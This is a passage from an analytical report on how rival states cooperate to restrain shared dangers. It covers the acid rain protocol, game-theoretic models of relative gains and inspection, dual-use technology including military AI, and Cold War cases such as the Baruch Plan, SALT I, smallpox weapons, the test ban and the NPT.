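A transboundary flux is the amount that crosses a country's border. The wording therefore allowed a party to comply by reducing what it sent abroad without reducing its total emissions. A small country could hardly do this, but the Soviet Union could clean up or close plants near its western border and build new ones far to the east, where most of the sulphur would fall on Soviet land. Murdoch and Sandler add that the protocol covered only part of Soviet territory.

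The protocol also required very little disclosure. A government could show that it had cut its emissions by 30 per cent with two national totals, one for 1980 and one for a later year. It did not have to say which plants had produced the sulphur or let foreigners inside them. This kind of verification would have been useless for missiles, but it made signing easier for a government that regarded the location of a power station as sensitive.

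The United States and Britain did not sign. The US government was in the middle of a ten-year research programme on acid rain, and it reached an agreement with Canada only after that programme reported, around 1990. British scientists and politicians disputed the Norwegian findings on fish. According to the Swedish institute's account, a senior member said at a Royal Society meeting in 1980 that every important result by a non-British scientist needed confirming. A joint research programme funded by Britain's electricity and coal industries confirmed the main findings, but it ran until 1990. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, offer a simpler explanation, that Britain received much less foreign sulphur than the countries that signed.

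### Whether the treaty reduced the sulphur

European emissions of sulphur dioxide have fallen by 80 per cent or more from their peak around 1980. Much of the early fall came before the protocol. By the figures in Murdoch and Sandler's appendix, eight of the European countries that ratified it, or just under half, had already met the target in 1985, the year they adopted it. Some of the changes in sulphur emissions work out as follows:

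| Country | Ratified | 1980–85 | 1980–90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Yes | −56% | −62% |
| West Germany | Yes | −25% | −71% |
| Soviet Union | Yes | −13% | −33% |
| Czechoslovakia | Yes | −10% | −21% |
| East Germany | Yes | +26% | +12% |
| Britain | No | −24% | −23% |
| Poland | No | +5% | −22% |

By 1990 Britain had cut its emissions more than East Germany or Czechoslovakia, although they had ratified the treaty and Britain had not. Governments had other reasons to burn less coal and oil. The energy crisis of the 1970s changed policy in many countries, and in Britain Margaret Thatcher was trying to break the political power of the coal miners.

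Arce and Sandler report that countries had on average made two thirds of the required cut before anyone drafted the protocol. They conclude that treaties like this one mostly "codify Nash behavior", meaning that they record what each country would have done anyway in its own interest. Barrett similarly argues that the excellent compliance records of almost all treaties may only mean that governments sign what they already intend to do.

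The case against the treaty is weaker than this suggests. After allowing for differences in income, political freedom and the sulphur countries received from others, Murdoch and Sandler found that ratifiers' cuts beyond the 30 per cent target were about 123,000 tons larger than non-ratifiers'. This may mean only that the countries keenest to cut sulphur ratified. In the published version of the study, Murdoch, Sandler and Sargent (1997) also found that the model explained the sulphur cuts well.

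The strongest evidence for an effect comes from *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?* (Isaksen, 2018), which compared ratifying countries with a "synthetic control group", a statistical estimate of what their emissions would have been without the protocol. Ten years on, their sulphur dioxide emissions were on average 22 per cent lower than that estimate. Earlier studies had found no effect, which Isaksen attributes partly to flaws in their methods. However, those ten years include the collapse of communism and of much of Eastern Europe's heavy industry. Grennfelt and colleagues date the first substantial cuts in the East to the same time. It is hard to be sure that any comparison has removed the effect of so large a disturbance.

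A treaty without penalties might still work through embarrassment, because a government that sees its neighbours' pledges beside its own may not want to come last. In *European acid rain* (1993), the political scientist Marc Levy called this "tote-board diplomacy", after the boards on which charity drives display what each donor has pledged. Judging by the figures above, this pressure seems to have been better at producing signatures than cuts. The Czech scientist Bedřich Moldan told the symposium that Czechoslovakia signed when it clearly could not meet the target. Britain's emissions hardly changed between 1985 and 1990, so any embarrassment at staying out had had little effect by then.

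The protocol probably deserves some credit for the later cuts in Western Europe and very little for the early ones. Many of the parties also gave up little they had wanted to keep, so the protocol is only modest evidence that rivals can restrain themselves by treaty.

### Making a danger and gaining from its source

The rivals produced acid rain themselves, as they did missiles, and the remedy for both was mutual restraint. If cooperation were difficult because the rivals had created the hazard themselves, the acid rain negotiations should have gone like those over arms control.

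They were easier because a power station gave its owner no hold over the country downwind. Odén's "chemical warfare" was a figure of speech. East Germany burned brown coal for electricity, not to kill West German trees, and its government would have lost nothing in its contest with the West if the acid had disappeared. Equipment that strips sulphur from the smoke doesn't stop a power station from producing electricity. Missiles are different because the harm they can do to the other side is the reason for having them.

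Cheating also mattered less. If the Soviet Union had quietly ignored the protocol, it would have saved some money and harmed Finland's lakes, but the military balance would not have changed. Other governments risked so little that they could sign on the basis of national totals and a vague phrase about fluxes.

Cooperation between rivals therefore depends less on who makes a danger than on who gains power from its source. A government can admit that its own factories are causing harm and agree to clean them up, as long as doing so does not weaken it against an adversary.

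Pollution can be hard to cut even when it gives no country a strategic advantage. Nitrogen oxides, which also cause acid rain, are one example. In 1988 governments agreed only to bring them back to 1987 levels by the end of 1994. Murdoch and Sandler point out that more than half came from vehicles, whereas most sulphur came from power stations and industry, which governments could control more easily. Nitrogen oxides also travel further, so a country gets less of the benefit from its own cuts. By 1992 nitrogen oxide emissions in 22 European countries had fallen by an average of 1.7 per cent.

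## Why restraint of a contested technology is harder

A government that agrees to build fewer missiles gives up military strength, unlike one that cuts sulphur emissions, and it has to be confident that its rival is giving up as much. Political scientists offer three main explanations for why rivals rarely manage mutual restraint: one side may gain more than the other, inspectors may learn more than they need to, and a weapon may be hard to tell apart from civilian equipment.

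### Who gains more

The political scientist Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, argued that states worry about relative gains because no authority stands above them to protect the weaker from the stronger. A partner that gains more from a deal today may later turn the difference into military or bargaining power. Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, a set of study notes on the article, gives his formula for what a deal is worth to a state:

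U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain, W is its rival's gain, and *k* is how much the state cares about the gap between them. If *k* is zero, the state accepts any deal that leaves it better off. Two invented deals show what happens when *k* is higher.

| Deal | V | W | k | U | Decision | Refuses if *k* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 10 | 12 | 1 | 8 | Join | 5 |
| Arms | 3 | 5 | 2 | −1 | Refuse | 1.5 |

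In both deals, the rival gains 2 more than the state. The state accepts the vaccine deal because its own gain is large and it cares little about the gap. It refuses the arms deal even though that deal would leave it 3 better off. It would have accepted with a *k* of 1.

The two sides could try to solve this by sharing the gains more evenly. The arms deal is worth 8 in total, and if both sides have a *k* of 2, each will accept any share of at least 3.2. If *k* rises to 10, each needs at least 3.8, so the split must be almost even. Negotiators can divide money that finely, but weapons are much harder to divide because one side may have bigger missiles and the other more accurate ones, and nobody can say exactly how many of the first equal one of the second.

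Duncan Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) accepts that relative gains obstruct cooperation between two rivals, but argues that they matter much less if the problem is not a prisoner's dilemma. In the weapons table from the first section of this report, concern about the gap between the two sides' payoffs raises a lone builder's payoff from 3 to 3 + 3*k*, since the other side gets 0, while the payoff from mutual restraint stays at 2. Any concern for relative gains therefore makes cheating more tempting.

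In the stag hunt, the probability of the other hunter cooperating must now be at least (1 + 2*k*)/3, up from one third, for hunting stag to be worthwhile. When *k* is one half, this threshold is two thirds, so the hunters need more trust but can still catch the stag. Once *k* passes 1, each does better by hunting hare even when sure that the other will hunt stag, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Snidal's reply therefore holds for these payoffs only while *k* is fairly low.

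Snidal also finds that relative gains matter less when there are more than two competitors. A state that cooperates with one rival may fall slightly behind it but move ahead of all the states outside the deal. This would have done little to encourage cooperation in the Cold War, when each superpower measured itself mainly against the other.

Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) attributes a high *k* to the constraints that states face, whereas earlier theorists had assumed that some states cared more about gaps than others. In Powell's model, a state fears its rival's larger gain when the rival could use that gain in an attack and expect to win more than it would lose. If the losses from war would exceed anything a state could win by it, the gap matters much less, even between the same two governments.

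This seems the better way to understand *k*, because it explains why Washington and Moscow behaved so differently over smallpox and missiles at the same time. American officials resented the prestige Moscow stood to gain from fighting smallpox, but Moscow could not use that prestige to invade another country.

### Inspection that reveals too much

Even if two rivals found a fair split, each would still want to know that the other was keeping to it. Fear of secret cheating is the usual explanation for the failure of arms control, but Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that it can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't explain why governments refuse to admit inspectors. A government could let foreign inspectors go anywhere at any time, which would make any cheating obvious, and their salaries would be trivial beside the cost of an arms race.

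Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Inspection must therefore reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Coe and Vaynman call this conflict the transparency–security trade-off.

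Their model has one state that might arm and another that monitors it. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, the first state will not cheat secretly if

[λ + (1 − λ)τ] × S ≥ λG − c

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt. G is how much better off the cheat is with the new weapon than if it is caught and punished, and *c* is the cost of trying. S is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war, so it is the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. The cheat loses this reward if it is caught or if it succeeds, since success reveals the new weapon.

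Suppose λ is 0.1, *c* is 1 and S is 10. If the new weapon is worth 50, the monitoring state must detect at least about 33 per cent of attempts. If the weapon is worth 100, it must detect about 89 per cent. If any inspection good enough to detect more than 60 per cent would also expose the inspected state to attack, an agreement is possible for the weapon worth 50 but not for the one worth 100, even though both sides would be better off with an agreement in that case too.

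The model also implies that if inspection revealed only whether the other side was cheating, the two sides could always make a deal, however decisive the weapon. The monitoring state would see the other begin to arm and respond as fast as it would have without an agreement, so it would lose nothing by signing. That partly answers the worry that a few months of cheating might produce a permanent lead. But it assumes that a state can restart its own programme as quickly as if it had never stopped, which seems doubtful once it has closed factories and its engineers have found other work.

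Coe and Vaynman test the theory on several negotiations, including those between the world wars, when the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard where spies could watch, so nobody needed inspectors. Counting aircraft or ammunition stocks would have required inspectors, and Britain refused because its stocks were dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", which would have shown France that Britain could not keep its promise to defend the French.

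Iraq had ended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, and American officials took this as evidence that it was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed the inspections to protect his own life. The inspectors wanted access to his palaces and to the office that handled both weapons secrets and his personal security, while the CIA was using inspection teams to help people who planned to overthrow him. The United States invaded in 2003 and found no such weapons.

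Negotiators can sometimes make inspection safer. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles. Moscow refused, and American officials eventually realized they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their own factories either. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 allowed narrower inspections. American inspectors stood at the gate of a single Soviet missile plant with a sensor that could distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one without revealing how the permitted one was made. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both sides thought the checks were good enough.

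Coe and Vaynman suggest other ways to ease the trade-off. A neutral inspector could report whether a state was complying and nothing else, provided neither side could infiltrate its staff. Better satellites and sensors let each side see more without entering the other's territory. Open societies are also easier to watch from outside, which is one reason the United States usually asked for more inspection than the Soviet Union did.

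The theory's critics think it neglects whether governments want a deal in the first place. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that the ability to check a deal matters only once two governments are willing to make one. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute sceptical of arms control, doubts that hostile governments will ever limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals. It adds that Washington often overlooks violations to protect the negotiating process. If so, even perfect monitoring would fail to deter violations, because in Coe and Vaynman's model detection deters only when punishment follows.

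The naval treaties partly support the critics. Everyone could count battleships, but Germany and Japan still abandoned the limits when their politics changed. Political change can also help states reach an agreement. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026) summarizes Vaynman's more recent argument that uncertainty about a rival's domestic politics, such as after a change of leader, can make an agreement possible. The INF talks fit this argument, since Mikhail Gorbachev came to power between the failed round and the successful one. His government concluded that the Soviet military objected to inspection mostly to hide its own incompetence.

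Willingness and verification are probably harder to separate than either camp implies. Leaders who expect inspections to expose them have good reason to be unwilling, and those who do not want a deal can always demand better inspections.

### Telling a weapon from its civilian relatives

Most weapons are related to some civilian technology. Trucks carry soldiers as well as food, and a plant that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb. Nearly every modern arms agreement has limited something with this kind of *dual use*, even though dual use is often given as a reason why limits cannot work. Dual use must therefore be more of an obstacle in some cases than in others.

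Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain the difference with two variables. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. When it is low, inspectors need to look more closely. *Integration* is how deeply a technology is built into the armed forces and the economy. When it is high, close inspection is more dangerous to allow because it reveals more secrets unrelated to the agreement.

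Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Some changed character over time, so the study covers 29 cases. The examples below show the pattern they found.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles from about 1970: the fewest obstacles to limits | Warships and tanks: limits possible if inspection is narrow or unnecessary |
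| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear materials: limits possible with intrusive inspection | Drones and cyber weapons: almost no limits |

Only five cases fell in the bottom right-hand cell, and the one agreement among them, the ban on biological weapons, has no inspection system. Satellites moved into that cell during the 1970s. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978, Soviet negotiators wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans said the shuttle was a civilian craft, but could not find a way to prove it without revealing more than they wanted to. Détente was also ending, so dual use may not have been the only reason the talks failed.

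Weapons can also become easier to distinguish from other uses of the same technology. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched its satellites and tested its long-range missiles with the same rockets from the same pads. By 1970 it kept its missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and still stood in the open. This separation made the missiles much easier to count, although nobody had intended it to help arms control.

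Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be among the hardest technologies to limit. A model that plans deliveries may look much like one that plans air strikes, and an inspector who examined either closely enough to tell them apart would learn a great deal about both. They suggest that governments may do better to agree on how they use AI than on what they build. But a violation of such an agreement becomes visible only after the damage is done. Their prediction for AI is an extrapolation, since their data set covers only weapons and the vehicles that carry them. It leaves out technologies that improve other weapons, which include much of military AI.

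Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, finds AI slightly easier to monitor than this suggests. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialized chips in a building that uses a conspicuous amount of electricity. An outsider can find such a building as surely as a missile silo, but cannot easily tell what the chips are doing, because the same chips may serve a chatbot, a laboratory and an intelligence agency. Records of chip use could show that a country had kept to an agreement, and also how quickly it could mobilize the chips in a crisis.

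Daley therefore considers a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance without having to limit them. Even this agreement is conditional in a way that resembles Powell's argument, because a country whose lead in AI might become permanent has good reason to keep its progress secret. Daley also warns that AI will make inspectors better at working out secrets from harmless-looking records, which could make governments less willing to hand them over.

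### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt to limit nuclear weapons ran into all of these problems within a year of Hiroshima. In early 1946 the US government asked a board of consultants, whose leading physicist was Robert Oppenheimer, how the world might control atomic energy. According to HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced*, the board saw no prospect of security in a ban on atomic weapons that relied only on inspection and "similar police-like methods".

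According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the board made a more radical proposal, that an international Atomic Development Authority own or run the materials and plants needed to make a bomb. This was a clever answer to the dual-use problem. With national uranium plants banned, inspectors would not have to work out what a plant's managers intended, because any such plant would be a violation.

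President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept most of the plan but added "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. He announced the revised plan on 14 June 1946.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty to ban nuclear weapons. His draft required the destruction of all finished and unfinished atomic weapons within three months, according to Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021), an account from the Soviet side. Governments would discuss how to enforce the ban only after it took effect. Gromyko also refused to give up the veto.

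Both proposals ended with a world without atomic bombs, but each put the dangerous period in a different place:

| | First step | Later step | Who is exposed in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| American plan | International control begins | The United States gives up its bombs | The Soviet Union, under foreign control while its rival is still armed |
| Soviet plan | The United States destroys its bombs | Governments discuss enforcement | The United States, disarmed while nobody checks Soviet laboratories |

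Only the United States had atomic bombs, so whether disarmament or controls came first, one side would be exposed for a time. Washington would not give up its bombs without controls, because it was rapidly demobilizing its army and feared the Soviet troops in Europe. Moscow saw the American plan as a way to preserve an American monopoly. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that the plan might have locked in the American advantage, even if only for a short time. Some of that advantage would have remained after the last bomb was gone, because American scientists would still have known how to build one.

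The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on cables from Stalin's files, shows that Soviet leaders were open to some form of inspection. In October 1946 a Soviet scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that their position was weak because they appeared to oppose all verification. Molotov then suggested adding permanent international inspection to the Soviet proposals, and Stalin agreed. But the inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto.

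The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals on 31 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect because the Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council.

The evidence suggests that a better timetable would not have saved the Baruch Plan, even one in which the United States gave up some bombs each time the Soviet Union opened some of its plants. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said some forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have abandoned it. A Soviet diplomat told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control.

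American officials were not much more flexible. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union would need another ten or twenty years to build a bomb, though it tested its first in August 1949. The Carnegie Endowment describes a growing belief among prominent officials that the United States could and should keep its monopoly. A government that expects to stay ahead for twenty years has little reason to bargain away its lead.

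The argument over sequence was therefore real, but it also suited two governments that did not want to give up the bomb, as the critics of Coe and Vaynman would have predicted. Relative gains explain the failure better than verification does, because each side was comparing a world in which only America had the bomb with one in which both countries did, and inspections could not have made Moscow see the two as equal.

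### Launchers, defences and warheads

On 26 May 1972 President Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow, the result of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). A five-year interim agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. The United States could keep 1,054 launchers on land and the Soviet Union about 1,600, with separate limits for submarines. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each.

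A very similar proposal had failed in 1964, when the United States suggested freezing both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defences at their existing levels, with extensive on-site inspections. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections, and some American officials privately did not want them either. Three things changed between 1964 and 1972.

The first change was in the military balance. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union far behind in missiles. By 1972 it had more land-based missile launchers than the United States, which had more bombers and better technology. A freeze therefore no longer locked in a clear lead for either side.

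Verification had also become easier. Coe and Vaynman credit spy satellites, which could now count missile silos without anyone visiting them. The satellites could detect a silo but not the missile inside it, so the negotiators limited launchers. Each country promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its launchers from them. The ABM Treaty relied on the same method, which was practical because missile defence needed huge radars that took years to build.

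Finally, the Soviet Union had moved its missiles into silos while its space rockets stayed on open pads. Vaynman and Volpe give this change more weight than the satellites, because American intelligence could already identify the main Soviet space facilities in 1962 but could not distinguish them from the missile programme. Both changes probably mattered, since good photographs are of little use if missile and space facilities look the same.

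All three obstacles had eased by 1972, so the success of SALT I cannot show which had mattered most. The lack of any limits on multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) in the agreements is more informative. MIRVs allow one missile to carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. American engineers developed them during the 1960s, and the United States first tested them in 1968 and began to deploy them in 1970.

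Verification partly explains why the governments limited only launchers and not warheads. Satellites could photograph a closed silo but could not show how many warheads were on the missile inside. Counting them would have required inspectors to open the nose cone at the missile base, and Moscow had refused such inspections for years. General mistrust can't explain the difference, because the same governments negotiated over both launchers and warheads in the same talks.

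But a country has to test multiple warheads in flight before it can rely on them, and the other side could watch many of those tests with radar and other sensors. A ban on testing might therefore have stopped a country that did not yet have the weapon, without inspectors on its soil. In 1970 the United States proposed to ban testing and deployment, but it also insisted on inspections. The Soviet Union proposed to ban production and deployment but allow testing.

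As with the Baruch Plan, each proposal favored the country that made it. The United States had been testing for almost two years and would have kept what it had learned under a ban on further tests. The Soviet Union had not yet tested and wanted to catch up before it stopped. Concern about relative gains would have been a serious obstacle even with perfect verification, because one side was ahead in a technology that both considered valuable.

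Multiple warheads made the limit on launchers much less useful. By 1975 the United States had 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each, for a total of 1,650 warheads, but the agreement counted only the 550 launchers. The Soviet Union began testing its own multiple warheads in 1973, and its larger missiles could carry more of them. Henry Kissinger, who had led the negotiations for the United States as Nixon's adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences.

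Under the ABM Treaty, the two governments successfully restrained a contested technology that they both wanted. Each had begun to build missile defences, and the treaty kept those defences small for three decades. A defence that worked would have made the other side's missiles useless, so the other side would have built more missiles to overwhelm it. Each country could therefore save money and avoid another round of building by holding back, as long as its rival did the same.

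In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) identifies three aims in negotiating limits: to reduce weapons, to make war less likely and to gain an advantage. He finds that the Nixon administration pursued all three in the ABM Treaty. Coe and Vaynman cite his finding that the United States preferred to limit the kinds of weapons in which the Soviet Union was stronger.

Two governments can each believe they gained an advantage from the same deal, even if one side's relative gain is always the other's loss, because V and W in Grieco's formula are estimates and each government makes its own. The Soviet Union could value its larger number of launchers while the United States valued its lead in multiple warheads, and both could think they had done well. The US Senate was less satisfied, and later in 1972 Congress asked that any future treaty not leave the United States with lower limits than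 the Soviet Union.

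## Dangers that were both a shared hazard and a weapon

The superpowers limited a weapon directly in the ABM Treaty. More often they looked for a *separable danger*, one that rivals can reduce without limiting the capability that gives either side its advantage. Several Cold War dangers were both shared hazards and weapons, and the prospects for agreement depended heavily on whether the two governments could address the hazard separately from the weapon.

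### Smallpox as a weapon

While Soviet laboratories made vaccine for the eradication campaign, Soviet military scientists were turning smallpox into a weapon. The main witness is Kanatjan Alibekov, a senior official in the secret programme who defected to the United States in 1992 and took the name Ken Alibek. Tucker reports in *The Smallpox Destruction Debate* that Alibek told the CIA the Soviet Union had developed a highly lethal strain and stockpiled several tons of the virus.

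President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that the Soviet government decided to do essentially the opposite at about the same time. Both countries then joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing, producing and possessing biological weapons but allows defensive research on the same germs. The Soviet Union violated the convention for more than fifteen years, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*.

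The convention had no inspectors, so the Soviet Union ran little risk of being caught violating it. Soviet officials also said they doubted that the Americans had really stopped. A laboratory that studies a germ to defend against it looks much like one that studies it for use as a weapon, so neither government could easily have proved its innocence.

There is strong evidence that the smallpox weapon existed, although much of the detail comes from Alibek alone. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive biological programme. In *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan*, Atlas and Clover consider it unquestionable that the programme developed smallpox as a weapon.

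A Soviet smallpox weapon may have caused an outbreak in 1971 in Aralsk, a Soviet port on the Aral Sea. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies describes a Soviet health official's report that a young fisheries technician fell ill after a research voyage and infected her brother. The disease eventually reached ten people, of whom three died. The Soviet Union tested biological weapons on an island in the same sea. Al Zelicoff, a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, suspects that the ship sailed too close to the island during a test, which would make Soviet citizens the weapon's first known victims. The laboratory's article *Sandia’s Al Zelicoff searches for clues to Soviet super smallpox strain* adds that a former Soviet chief sanitary physician indicated in a 2001 interview that the government knew of an accident.

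A more damaging claim is that the weapon strain came from India during the eradication years. The claim comes from Alibek, whose memoir *Biohazard* (1999) dates the strain to 1967, the first year of the enlarged campaign. If Soviet personnel collected it while helping India fight the disease, the campaign was the source of the weapon strain.

The claim that the Soviets plotted to collect a smallpox strain from an Indian village for use as a weapon is plausible but poorly supported. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (2002) says that smallpox killed close to half of those it infected in India and Bangladesh, compared with about a tenth in Africa. That difference would have given weapon makers a reason to prefer an Indian strain. Science First Hand's *Smallpox* prints a photograph, supplied by a Russian state research centre, of a strain from India. But Moscow housed one of the WHO's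 two reference laboratories, so one would expect it to hold Indian samples. *Super Strain of Smallpox Suspected in Unreported 1971 Soviet Outbreak* treats which strain the Soviets tested as an open question. Military scientists could also have simply taken an Indian sample from the reference collection years later.

The smallpox eradication campaign succeeded even though Soviet military scientists were working on the virus as a weapon, partly because the Americans in the campaign did not know about that work. Doctors could eradicate the natural disease without first resolving how armies might use the virus.

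But eradication also made smallpox more dangerous and more valuable as a weapon. Most countries stopped routine vaccination after 1980, and Tucker notes that most Americans born after 1972 had no protection. An attack on a vaccinated population would have achieved much less.

### The last stocks of the virus

The United States and the Soviet Union still had to decide what to do with their stocks of smallpox virus. In 1975, 74 laboratories told the WHO that they held samples. Three years later, an accident at a laboratory in Birmingham, England, infected two people and killed one. Countries then destroyed their samples or handed them over, and by 1983 only two authorized collections remained, one in Atlanta and one in Moscow. The WHO could not check whether anyone had kept samples back.

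In 1994 Russia moved its smallpox collection to Vector, a laboratory in Siberia, without asking the WHO first. Alibek had told the Americans two years earlier that Vector had helped turn the virus into a weapon.

WHO advisers had recommended destroying both collections by the end of 1993, and in 1996 the World Health Assembly set a new date of June 1999. Shortly before that date, under American pressure, it approved more research instead. India insisted on a deadline at the end of 2002, but after the terrorist and anthrax attacks of 2001 the Assembly extended the research indefinitely.

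Tucker calls the two camps destructionists and retentionists. Destructionists fear a laboratory accident or a scientist who smuggles out a sample. They also argue that once the official stocks were destroyed, the world could treat anyone who possessed the virus as a criminal. Retentionists reply that the greater danger comes from stocks that governments may have hidden, and that researchers need the live virus to develop drugs and better vaccines against an attack. They think destroying the known samples would create a false sense of security.

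Lev Sandakhchiev, who directed Vector, sided with those who wanted to keep the smallpox virus stocks. In *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks*, he writes that during the Cold War there was great pressure to destroy the stocks to build confidence between the superpowers. He had an obvious professional interest in keeping them, though American officials also concluded that they should be kept.

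Destroying the collections would do little to build confidence, because nobody could verify that the destruction was complete. A scientist could have removed a vial years earlier, and a tiny sample is enough to grow more. Those who favor destruction are right that each collection carries some risk, but the rivals did not trust each other enough to rule out samples kept outside the two collections.

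### Fallout

Nuclear tests in the open air scattered radioactive dust around the world. In 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Parents in many countries also learned that fallout was getting into their children's milk. La Radioactivité's *Testing Nuclear Weapons* calls these tests the source of the largest collective dose of uncontrolled radiation to date.

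Fallout was a by-product of nuclear tests, much as sulphur was a by-product of power stations. Governments tested to find out whether their warheads worked, but the fallout also landed on their own people. They could keep testing and avoid most of the fallout by exploding the bombs underground.

On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The following counts come from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. The breakdown by type was checked against *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006*, a table from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI.

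| Tests | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric or underwater, to the end of 1963 | 215 | 219 |
| Underground, to the end of 1963 | 132 | 2 |
| **All tests to the end of 1963** | **347** | **221** |
| Atmospheric or underwater, after 1963 | 0 | 0 |
| Underground, after 1963 | 683 | 494 |

Neither superpower tested in the atmosphere again, but both tested more often than before. The American average rose from about 20 tests a year to about 24, and the Soviet average from 17 to 18, leaving out 1959 and 1960, when both had suspended testing. Some of the Soviet explosions were for civil engineering, but the Arms Control Association says the overwhelming majority of all nuclear tests served to develop weapons or study their effects.

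The treaty left part of the hazard in place. According to the United Nations, a fully contained underground explosion releases negligible fallout, but one that vents to the surface can release a great deal, and many vented. France and China refused to sign, and SIPRI's table lists 46 French and 23 Chinese atmospheric tests after 1963, the last in 1980.

The treaty's scope depended largely on what each side could verify. Each superpower could detect an atmospheric explosion from outside the other's territory, partly by collecting the debris that drifted across the border. Underground explosions were harder to detect because they resembled small earthquakes. President Kennedy's negotiators wanted a ban on all tests to include at least seven inspections a year at the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three. The treaty left out underground tests,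 so it did not need inspectors.

The treaty still gave the United States a relative advantage, because the Americans knew far more about underground testing, the only kind that remained legal. Moscow probably accepted this because it had just carried out 136 atmospheric or underwater tests in 1961 and 1962, and because it could learn to test underground. The treaty made testing less convenient for the Soviet Union but did not prevent it from developing new warheads.

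American military leaders accepted the treaty for much the same reason. Kennedy won them over by promising an ambitious programme of underground tests. This promise made ratification easier but also meant that the treaty did little to slow the arms race.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty may have helped the arms race continue. Fallout had turned many people who cared little about strategy against nuclear testing, and much of that public pressure faded once tests moved underground. The Soviet Union kept testing until 1990 and the United States until 1992. In 1996 governments agreed on a treaty banning all nuclear tests, but it has not entered into force, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

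### Keeping the bomb from others

The United States and the Soviet Union also hoped that the 1963 treaty would make it harder for other countries to develop nuclear weapons, since a newcomer that signed would have to conduct even its first tests underground. Kennedy warned that year that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Each additional nuclear power would mean more leaders who could start a nuclear war and perhaps draw in a superpower that wanted to stay out.

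The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 dealt with this danger by dividing countries into two groups. Those that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised not to help others get them. The rest promised not to acquire any and agreed to let international inspectors check their civilian nuclear plants. In return, they received a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

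The superpowers had to settle a quarrel over West Germany before they could agree on the treaty. The United States had proposed a fleet of nuclear-armed ships that its NATO allies would own and crew together, partly to satisfy the West Germans without giving them a bomb of their own. The Soviet government remembered the German invasion of 1941 and would not accept a treaty that allowed such a fleet. The United States eventually dropped the proposal but kept the nuclear weapons it had already stationed in Europe under American control. In August 1967 the two governments presented identical drafts of the treaty.

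Each superpower therefore gave up the option of arming its allies with nuclear weapons. This was real mutual restraint, but they gave up none of the weapons they aimed at each other. According to the Arms Control Association's yearly figures, the United States carried out 408 more nuclear tests after the NPT took effect in 1970, and the Soviet Union carried out 400.

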